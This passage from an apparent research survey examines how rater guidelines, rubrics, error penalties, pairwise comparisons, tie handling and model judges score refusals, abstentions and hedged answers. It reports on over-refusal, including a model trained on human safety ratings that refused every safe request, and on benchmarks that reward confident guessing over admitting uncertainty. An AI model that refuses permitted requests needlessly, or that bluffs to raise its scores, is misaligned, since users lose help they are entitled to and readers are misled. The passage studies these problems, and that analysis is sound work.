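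A second result comes closer to isolating the effect of the instructions. As training of the helpful and harmless model continued, raters with the new instructions scored its harmlessness lower, while an automatic measure of absolute harmfulness showed the same kind of model becoming less harmful. The researchers attribute this to the model growing more evasive, which the new instructions penalized and the automatic measure did not. The two scores may also differ because they came from different conversations, since the automatic measure covered only 64 hand-picked prompts.

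The new models in that paper learned about harm from the judgments of a language model guided by 16 written principles, instead of from human judgments. They were almost never evasive, but too much training made them harsh towards users or led them to add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, although the researchers based this on reading examples and didn't measure it.

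### Written rules for refusals

Mu and colleagues wanted more control over refusals than general principles gave them. They found that raters fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. When judging responses about self-harm in one experiment, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

The researchers divided requests into three groups. Requests for criminal advice, for example, should get a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. People who express a wish to harm themselves should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their feelings but declines to supply methods. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only mention a dangerous subject.

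They then broke the rules into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". For each response, a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is:

R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the estimated probabilities, or a combination of them, and each w is its weight. Fitting adjusts the weights so that the response the rules rank higher scores at least 1 point more wherever possible. People had to label only 518 responses, which the researchers used to check and improve the language model's estimates.

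The researchers compared this method with ordinary human ratings of safety:

| Data used in training | Safe requests not refused | Responses free of disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Plus human safety ratings | 84.7% | 100% |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The rules reduced needless refusals from about 15% to 3% but led to some unsafe responses. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe response is compared with a needless refusal. Mu and colleagues combine the two measures into an average that favours the rules, but a developer worried about rare disasters might choose the model whose responses were 100% safe.

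The human raters had detailed scoring guidelines too, and several months' experience with similar ones, so the comparison isn't between rules and personal taste. The two methods differed in how they used the rules to train the model. In one, people applied the rules to examples and a reward model learned from those examples, while in the other a language model applied the rules directly during training.

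A model trained on human ratings may not learn what the researchers intended. The first model Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. They had told raters to collect diverse responses but hadn't said how often to include a bad refusal, and only a third of the examples for safe requests had one. As a result, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added more bad refusals and trained again, which produced the 84.7% in the table.

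Even if every rating in that first dataset was correct, a gap in the instructions about which responses to collect was enough to make a model refuse everything.

Members of the research team who knew the policy well judged the final responses. Their judgments show how closely a model followed OpenAI's rules, but not whether users would agree with those rules.

### Credit for partial answers

Developers have since given more credit to responses that fall between an answer and a refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer alternative. The rater or model judge can now assess how much harm the response could do and how useful it is within safety limits, without first deciding whether the request deserves a refusal.

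The paper reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, was more helpful than the older o3 and that its mistakes were less severe. It also gave more partial answers and fewer flat refusals. The two models differ in many other ways, but human and automated evaluations also favoured the new method in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar shift across the research field, from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

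Published behaviour specifications, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's guidance on legal advice, have also changed. A rater who uses an old version of either as a rubric could mark down a response that the company now wants.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a partial answer. Mu and colleagues count a response as complying if it answers at least some part of the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) classifies a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. "Some painkillers interact with lithium, but I won't say which" would count as complying under the first definition and as a refusal under the second. A developer who replaces refusals with partial answers could therefore report a large fall in refusals or almost none, depending on the definition.

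### Separate scores for truth and information

A rubric can also score separate qualities of an abstention instead of rating it overall. In *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the 817-question test from which Nahar and colleagues took their questions, each answer gets one score for truthfulness and another for informativeness. An answer is truthful if it doesn't assert anything false, so "I have no comment" passes. That reply fails on informativeness unless nobody could know the answer, as with a question about who won the 2032 presidential election.

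The evaluators choose from a list of descriptions, such as "mostly true" or "qualified truth", and a fixed table converts each description into a score between 0 and 1. The last column below multiplies the two scores, as Lin and colleagues did for one of their overall measures:

| Response | Truth | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correct answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "I have no comment", unanswerable question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
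| Hedged correct answer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Hedged false answer | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| "I have no comment", answerable question | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Full false answer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

An abstention gets full marks for truth but scores slightly below a hedged falsehood when truth and informativeness are multiplied. An example of a hedged falsehood is saying that you aren't sure what percentage of the brain people use but think it's around 10%. In their main results, Lin and colleagues instead count the answers that score at least 0.5 on both measures, so an abstention on an answerable question earns nothing, the same as a confident falsehood.

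Reporting truthfulness and informativeness separately prevents a cautious model from looking more knowledgeable than it is. With its ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers to 20.4% of the questions. When it was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, that share rose to 58.1%, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The instruction mostly replaced falsehoods with uninformative responses. This helps people who would have believed the falsehoods, but it didn't make the model much better at answering.

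Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, also taught their raters to judge truthfulness separately from informativeness. They told raters to mark "I am not sure" as truthful but uninformative. "7 years of bad luck" is an informative but untruthful answer to the question of what happens when you smash a mirror. Two raters following these instructions can give identical scores even if they disagree about which response is better.

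### How much should a wrong answer cost?

To rank models, someone eventually has to combine truth and information into a single score. A simple way is to give 1 point for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when:

p > k / (1 + k)

Imagine a model that takes a test with 100 questions. It is certain of 60 answers, all correctly, and has a 30% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 whatever k is. If it guesses, it can expect 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones:

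| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −12 | 60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess, however unlikely it is to be right. With a penalty of k = 1, it should abstain on the hard questions. With k = 3, guessing on them would lose it more points than it earned on the easy ones.

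The choice of k can also reverse a ranking of real models without any change in their responses. The next table rescores the TruthfulQA results, treating answers that were both true and informative as right, untrue ones as wrong, and the rest as abstentions. Scores are per 100 questions:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 87 | 81 | 69 |
| GPT-3, prompted to abstain if unsure | 21.4 | −20.5 | −104.3 |
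| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 18.2 | −61.4 | −220.6 |
| UnifiedQA, smallest version | 8.0 | −34.0 | −118.0 |

The ordinary GPT-3 beats UnifiedQA, a model about 3,000 times smaller, when the penalty k is 0, but loses badly when k is 1 or more. UnifiedQA gave fewer answers that were both true and informative, but half of its answers were true statements that told the reader nothing. Some of these were probably irrelevant remarks, which a stricter rubric might not count as abstentions. A program that replied "I have no comment" to everything would have beaten all three models at any penalty of 1 or more.

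### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that k = 0 is close to the norm in AI testing and that this helps explain why models keep inventing facts. They first give a statistical reason why models make false statements at all. A model learns facts from text, and some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern it could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

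Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues say that tests discourage this. They compare a model that never makes things up and admits when it's unsure with an otherwise identical model that always guesses. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the second model will score higher, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to choose it.

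"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but the paper concluded that "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer with invented details. In several of the benchmarks, a language model grades the answers and may accept a bluff as correct, which further encourages guessing.

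The mathematical claim is sound, because if blanks and mistakes both score zero, an answer with any chance of being right is worth giving. The causal claim is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues don't train models under different scoring rules, so they can't show how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. The satisfaction ratings and preference data in earlier sections suggest that raters are another cause, because a model could learn from them to guess even if every benchmark penalised errors. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

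The nine benchmarks also don't all penalise honesty in the same way. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and a model could sensibly abstain on many of them. IFEval uses a program to check whether a response follows instructions, and "I don't know" would seldom be a reasonable response to those.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none. This is the formula above, solved for k. A confidence target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 75% gives 3, and a target of 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't match its formula.) Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT.

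Researchers had already built special tests that penalise false answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to do the same, since a developer can ignore a special test if the famous ones still reward guessing. They also want benchmarks to state the penalty openly, so that a good model can decline to answer more often when the penalty is higher. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outranks a bold one depends on the penalty the tester chose.

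Asking a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer may not be enough. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A stated penalty for wrong answers gives the model a precise threshold, but the model still has to estimate how likely it is to be right. The model that Leng and colleagues trained was barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so no scoring rule could have made it abstain on the questions it would get wrong without also improving this skill.

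It is also unclear whether the lesson would carry over to ordinary conversations, where users don't attach penalties to their questions. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a 75% confidence target and keep guessing otherwise. To test this, researchers could train one model with stated penalties and another without them, then compare how often each invents an answer when the user doesn't mention confidence.

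### Same responses, different instructions

Showing the same responses to raters with different instructions would directly measure the effect of the instructions. The laboratories' own records don't provide this comparison. Ouyang and colleagues changed the priorities between training and evaluation, but the contractors also saw different responses. Anthropic changed the instructions, the workers and the models at the same time.

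Mu and colleagues held the responses fixed in one test, but used reward models in place of people. For each request that called for a hard refusal, they compared an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The reward model trained only on helpfulness didn't separate the three kinds of response. When the written rules were added, the ideal refusal received the highest total reward and the forbidden content the lowest. The researchers had generated these responses to fit the rules, so the test shows that the rules worked as intended on clear cases. Real responses would include more borderline cases.

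A similar test with people would be cheap. Researchers could show raters a correct answer, a wrong answer, a hedge and an abstention to the same question, and randomly assign each rater one of three instructions: choose the more helpful response, put truthfulness first, or apply a stated penalty for errors. If abstentions won far more often in the second and third groups, the wording of the task would explain much of the low value of "I don't know" in existing preference data. If abstentions kept losing, it would probably be because raters can't recognise the wrong answer, and changing their priorities wouldn't fix that.

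### Who sets the penalty?

The experiments in earlier sections imply very different values of k. Zhou and Marcoccia and their colleagues set k at 1 in their games. The 75% threshold in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues corresponds to k = 3. The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected imply a k of about −0.6, meaning that a false answer earned more than half the credit of a correct one, with an explained non-answer counted as zero.

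Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it might cause. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user, and they are content with somewhat arbitrary, or even random, confidence thresholds if the prompt states them. That works for an exam, but a chatbot that is 60% sure of an answer still has to decide whether that is enough for the question.

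The people who write rubrics have mostly made such choices themselves. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe their 16 principles as fairly ad hoc and say that a wider group should develop future ones. Mu and colleagues take the policy as given and assume that the relevant parties have already debated it. Lin and colleagues also chose the score of 0.1 for an uninformative "I have no comment", and a different number would change that response's place in the table.

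If a project leaves its criteria open, the raters' habits set the penalty for a wrong answer by accident, and nobody may know what that penalty is. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many annotation projects specify their criteria only loosely, especially for experts, and expect a reward model to learn the relevant factors from the ratings. A rubric can remove some disagreement by defining words such as "helpful", which Ghafouri and colleagues warn may be interpreted differently by different raters.

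Instructions and rubrics can't remove all disagreement. Two outside researchers helped check TruthfulQA, and one of them disagreed with 7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues attribute some of this to haste, but doubt the rate could fall below 0.5% with such informal questions. Mu and colleagues' rules also left room for disagreement about which requests were safe. When an automatic system decided that the model should comply, human labels matched that decision only 85% of the time. In the HealthBench data, physicians with written criteria still disagreed on more than a fifth of cases.

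When raters agree under a rubric, they may be setting aside their own opinions. For example, a rater may think a mostly sound answer with one mistake is more useful than "I don't know", but will still vote for the abstention if the rubric ranks abstentions above all wrong answers. The data then won't show the disagreement. A developer could record it by asking some raters for two verdicts, one under the rubric and one based on their own opinion.

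## What changes when responses are compared in pairs?

When a rater sees an abstention next to an answer, even a false answer suggests that the question could be answered. A rater who scores the abstention alone doesn't get this hint, so comparing responses in pairs could make people harsher towards abstentions. No study seems to have tested this by having people judge the same abstentions both ways.

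### What the other response suggests

A rater who knows nothing about lithium and sees only "I don't know whether those two interact" might decide that the question is hard and the reply reasonable. If the rater also sees "Yes, the two are safe together," the abstention looks like a failure, because the other model was apparently able to answer. This happens whether or not the other model's answer is correct.

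Developers collect comparisons partly because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. That is true of poems and emails, but much less so of factual claims the rater can't check.

The other response can also make a rater view an abstention more favorably. "I don't know" looks sensible next to an obviously absurd answer, and an abstention that explains why the evidence is weak may make the rater more suspicious of a confident answer.

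People dislike non-answers even when they have no other answer to compare them with. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw one response per question and gave bare non-answers an average of 1.23 out of 5. Comparing responses in pairs can't add much to this penalty because the rating is already near the bottom of the scale, but it might add more to the penalty for a hedge or an explained abstention.

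### Rating and ranking the same responses

For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had annotators score responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 1 to 7. Annotators separately chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences and compared these with the direct choices on 500 pairs.

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14.2%, they produced opposite winners.

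Much of the conflict between ratings and rankings may be ordinary disagreement between annotators rather than an effect of the format. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's ranking matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time.

The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the rankings version won 45.1% of the time, the ratings version 39.2% and the original model 33.9%. When people scored responses separately, the two versions improved on the original by similar amounts, about 4 and 5 points.

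In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had each annotator score two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and other qualities, then choose the better one. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. So annotators could clearly prefer one of two refusals that both score 1, perhaps because it gives a reason. That preference would help a developer improve the wording of refusals, but without the scores the developer wouldn't know that both responses were useless.

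Model judges have shown a larger difference between formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that four open models had judged the worse of a pair. They had another model rewrite these responses in an assertive tone, "leaving no room for doubt", without changing the facts. The rewriting reversed 35.5% of verdicts when judges compared the responses directly, but 9.0% when they scored each one separately.

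Some of that stability could come from a scale too coarse to register small differences. When two responses followed all the formatting instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, while judges comparing them directly called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. But when the worse response broke an instruction and sounded assertive, judges scoring separately still identified the better one, and judges comparing directly did so much less reliably. If people behave similarly, a confident error would have a greater advantage over a hedged answer when the two are compared directly than when they are rated separately.

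None of these three studies reports separate results for non-answers. The experiment by Tripathi and colleagues is the most relevant because it varied how confident responses sounded, but models judged the responses, and every response attempted the task.

### Why MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't settle the matter

It is tempting to blame the comparison format for the higher disagreement in MultiPref (39% of pairs, against 24% in HelpSteer2). But the two datasets also had different prompts and annotators, and each of MultiPref's annotators judged about three times as many examples. At least three other differences could matter:

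- **What raters saw.** HelpSteer2's annotators reviewed both responses before scoring either, so the contrast between them could affect their scores too.
- **Number of votes.** MultiPref had four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 had three to five. If each rater had an independent 10% chance of dissenting, three raters would split on 27% of pairs and four on 34%.
- **Definitions.** Because Zhang and colleagues inferred HelpSteer2's preferences from scores, a small preference that didn't change either score became a tie.

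Wang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they had HelpSteer2's annotators choose directly between responses from that dataset. The quadratic-weighted kappa for these choices was 0.489, compared with the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues reported for HelpSteer2. This suggests that annotators agreed more when they chose between responses, which is the opposite of what the gap between the two datasets suggests. However, the scales differed, and Wang and colleagues excluded votes that neither response was valid, so the format may not explain this difference either.

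### How strong was the preference?

Training usually keeps only the winner of each pair, but the strength of the preference can be used too. Wang and colleagues recorded the strength of each preference as m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and tried two ways of using it. With r_c and r_r as the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, training minimises one of these quantities:

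- ordinary Bradley-Terry: −log logistic(r_c − r_r)
- with a margin: −log logistic(r_c − r_r − m)
- scaled: −m × log logistic(r_c − r_r)

The margin version pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled version makes a "much better" verdict count three times as much as a "slightly better" one.

On the safety part of RewardBench, where a reward model chooses between refusing an unsafe request and complying with it, accuracy was 90.5% with the ordinary version, 94.6% with the margin and 93.2% with scaling. But when the researchers started from a model already trained on helpfulness scores, the three results were nearly equal, at 93.7%, 94.0% and 94.3%. Preference strength seems to help with policy refusals mainly when the reward model hasn't learned from helpfulness scores, though the test doesn't cover abstentions.

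Strong preferences may also be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, people repeated 75 comparisons in a second session. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when they had first called it "much" better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly" better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance. If it is real, treating all votes equally gives too much weight to choices that people might not repeat.

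### Ties, "both are bad" and "unsure"

The available buttons determine what a rater can record about a non-answer. The table shows the likely results for two kinds of pair, with the second divided by whether the rater spots the error:

| Options | Two policy refusals | Abstention against an error the rater spots | Abstention against an error the rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | The better-worded refusal wins | Probably the abstention wins | The error wins |
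| Winner or tie | Tie, or a win on wording | The abstention wins, or a tie if both seem useless | The error wins |
| Winner, tie or "both are bad" | "Both are bad", or a tie if refusing was right | The abstention wins, or "both are bad" | The error wins |
| Winner, tie or "unsure" | Tie, or a win on wording | The abstention wins, or a tie | "Unsure" if the rater admits doubt, otherwise the error wins |

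A "both are bad" button lets raters distinguish two useless refusals from two appropriate ones, but it doesn't help a rater who believes a false answer. Only an "unsure" option addresses that problem, and only if raters are willing to use it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, so if a preference task lacks one, many guesses may be recorded as preferences.

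Wang and colleagues let annotators skip tasks they couldn't rate effectively, so a skip works like an unrecorded "unsure" vote. Recording these votes would be more useful, because a developer could then send a pair to an expert when a rater is unsure whether an answer beats an abstention.

Their annotators had no tie button but, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, could reject both responses as invalid. The guidelines don't make clear whether an abstention should beat a confident error. They rank following instructions above correctness, which favours an attempt, and allow a misleading response to beat one that doesn't follow the instructions at all. But in one of their examples, two wrong answers about the time in Singapore were both invalid, even though each gave a time, as the user had asked. One careful annotator could therefore vote for the error while another rejected both responses. The rule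 for unanswerable questions is clearer. Annotators should prefer the response that expresses uncertainty.

Arena lets users vote for a tie or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied nearly 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of these votes and "both are bad" made up 17.0%. They focused on about 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. Their published averages imply that, within this group, users chose "both are bad" in about 25% to 28% of comparisons flagged for a refusal and 16.6% of the rest. This supports the suspicion that many of the ties in Pasch's data came from users who disliked both responses. However, the flag doesn't separate policy refusals from other kinds, and the prompts that led to refusals may have been harder to answer well.

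Chen and colleagues describe a "both are bad" vote as a comparison with a threshold. If the rater perceives the quality of the responses as q_A and q_B, and r is the minimum acceptable quality, the rater rejects both when:

max(q_A, q_B) < r

Raters' threshold for an acceptable response seems to rise over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A judgment that a refusal is unacceptable may therefore mean something different from one year to the next, while a judgment that one response is better than another appears steadier. The researchers suggest asking raters to make a forced choice between the responses and to judge separately whether each one is acceptable.

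### What happens to the ties?

A "both are bad" vote is of little use if the developer later treats it as a tie or deletes it. When Chen and colleagues calculated ratings, they counted ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model. Under this rule, if a model expected to win 76% of its comparisons with a weaker model refuses, the weaker one also refuses, and the rater prefers neither, the stronger model loses rating points and the weaker one gains them.

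In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They found that ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions of later votes by about 1% to 3% in relative terms. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions, and hardly depended on how close the models' ratings were. Tang and colleagues didn't examine refusals, but a draw between two refusals may likewise show more about the request than about which model is better. Ignoring these draws would make the ranking fairer, but would also hide that neither model helped.

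Ties are also a problem in training. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" pairs before training on rankings, because the ordinary method can't learn from them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* also discarded ties, keeping 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. When the legal text didn't contain the answer, its rules treated any two attempts to answer as tied, even if one contained far more invented material than the other.

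*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model that can learn from rejections. It treats "reject all" as a third option with a reward of zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance that a rater rejects both responses is:

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Raters would reject both responses 79% of the time if they were refusals with rewards of −2, but only 6% of the time if they were good answers with rewards of 2. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict an even split in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. The option to reject both supplies the natural zero that such models lack, so a developer could see whether raters consider an abstention acceptable as well as whether it usually loses.

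### How majority voting deepens a penalty

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Suppose each rater independently prefers an abstention to a guess with probability p = 0.4. The abstention wins a majority of three votes with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.352

With five votes, the probability falls to 0.317. The next table shows what this does to the reward gap, and how often a model that originally abstained half the time would abstain after training with τ = 0.5, by the formula given earlier:

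| Votes per pair | Abstention wins | Reward gap | Abstains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.41 | 31% |
| 3, majority | 35% | 0.61 | 23% |
| 5, majority | 32% | 0.77 | 18% |

With 101 votes, the abstention would win only about 2% of the time. More votes give a more reliable estimate of which response most raters prefer, but keeping only the winner exaggerates how much they prefer it.

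Majority voting changes the result only when raters disagree about the same pair. If everyone preferred the abstention on 40% of pairs and the guess on the other 60%, voting would change nothing. Voting can also favour an abstention when most raters prefer it. If each rater has a 60% chance of preferring the abstention, it wins 65% of three-vote majorities. Majority voting therefore helps when raters usually spot the false answer and some miss it by accident, but it does harm when most of them believe the false answer.

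Wang and colleagues instead average the three most similar votes and remove the pair if the average rounds to zero, which removed 22% of their samples. They also remove pairs on which even those three votes are far apart. If two raters slightly prefer a guess and one slightly prefers an abstention, a majority vote records a loss for the abstention, but this filter drops the pair. Filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, largely because it removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

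The alternative is to train on every vote. If k of n raters prefer the abstention, the Bradley-Terry formula fits that pair best when it predicts a probability of k/n, so a two-to-one vote gives a target of 67% rather than 100%. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, accuracy at predicting individual votes fell only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. The distributional reward models described earlier are also trained to predict the disagreement among raters.

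Keeping every vote prevents the aggregation from increasing the penalty for abstaining, but it doesn't correct raters' mistakes. If 60% of raters choose a false answer because they can't tell it's false, the reward model will still learn to prefer it.

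## Do automated graders score non-answers as people do?

Model judges identify refusals and abstentions about as reliably as people do, but score them differently. In the largest comparison, two judges rated policy refusals much more favourably than Arena's users did, but rated technical refusals no more favourably overall. Judges have also marked down correct answers for containing a hedge, which people with an answer key did not do. Results for newer judges are mixed.

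These differences matter because models now do much of the scoring that people used to do. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models respond to safe and unsafe requests, used about 14.3 million judgments from two model judges. A person making one judgment a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 119 years to make that many. Developers also use model judges to choose the preferred responses in preference data and to rank models. If a judge scores "I'm not sure" too low, a model can learn to leave it out even if no human rater objected to it.

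### Recognising a non-answer

For *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), people labelled samples of 200 responses without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with the automatic labels 89% of the time on whether a response was an abstention (kappa 0.78) and 95% of the time on whether it was a refusal (kappa 0.90). The automatic abstention judge sometimes mistook a direct answer for an abstention, and it missed some replies that rejected a false premise with a bare "no". In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, the automatic judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 responses.

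The choice of judge can still change the measured refusal rate. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, had its judges assess whether a response did the task, regardless of tone. Two judges disagreed on 151 of 2,880 responses, and in 133 of those cases only the judge that *PowerBench* adopted labeled the response a refusal. Using the other judge would have lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 5 percentage points.

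### Policy refusals in Arena

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) took the 49,938 Arena comparisons from the earlier study of users and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge them too. Each could choose a winner or call a tie. The table gives the percentages won, lost and tied:

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
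| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Policy refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

GPT-4o chose policy refusals nearly four times as often as users did, and Llama chose them more than three times as often. Both judges still rejected these refusals more often than they chose them. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a judge usually preferred compliance when annotators were divided.

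The judges called far fewer ties than users did, which raised the win rate of every kind of response, including technical refusals. Subtracting losses from wins gives a fairer comparison, because a pair of policy refusals then adds nothing, whichever one the judge picks. For policy refusals, the result is −43 points with users, −19 with GPT-4o and −31 with Llama. For technical refusals, it is −30 with users, −32 with GPT-4o and −42 with Llama. So GPT-4o treated technical refusals much as users did, and Llama was harsher on them.

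Pasch's regressions show the same pattern. They adjust for the length of both responses, how similar each one's text is to the prompt, and the type of competing response. A policy refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o did and 23 when Llama did. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

Users therefore punished policy refusals more than technical ones, while both judges did the reverse. Leaving out ties, the users' votes imply a Bradley-Terry reward gap of about 1.8 for policy refusals and 1.1 for technical ones, while GPT-4o's verdicts imply 0.5 and 0.8. If a developer trained a model on GPT-4o's verdicts instead of users' votes, the model would lose less reward for saying "I won't" than for saying "I can't". It might then learn to present a lack of ability as a matter of policy,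 though nobody seems to have tested this.

As in the earlier study, the results for technical refusals don't isolate abstentions. Both judges date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Correct answers with a hedge

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five judges, including the two Pasch used. They used GPT-4o to add expressions of doubt or certainty to 2,000 answers to factual questions without changing the facts. The judges marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer. In a second test, with 823 examples, the judges had to pick the correct one of two responses to an instruction.

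The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written, and how often they picked the correct response in a pair:

| Judge | Correct answer accepted: plain → hedged | Correct response picked: neither hedged → only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
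| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers, but all five judges penalised hedging when comparing pairs of responses. Accuracy changed much less when both responses in a pair were hedged.

Hedges could also reverse a ranking of models. Llama 3 70B, acting as a judge, chose GPT-4o's responses over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses cut that share to 22.8%. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the hedges lowered the reward by about 1.6 points, roughly 13 times the 0.12 estimated from the older preference datasets. The comparison is rough because the responses were different, but it suggests that this judge penalized hedges far more than the raters in those datasets did.

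Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the factual answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for confident ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. The test shows that people who know the answer can ignore a hedge, which most of the model judges with the same information didn't do. Lee and colleagues conclude more broadly that human judges aren't biased against hedges, but unlike most raters who produce preference data, these people had the reference answer and only had to mark each response right or wrong.

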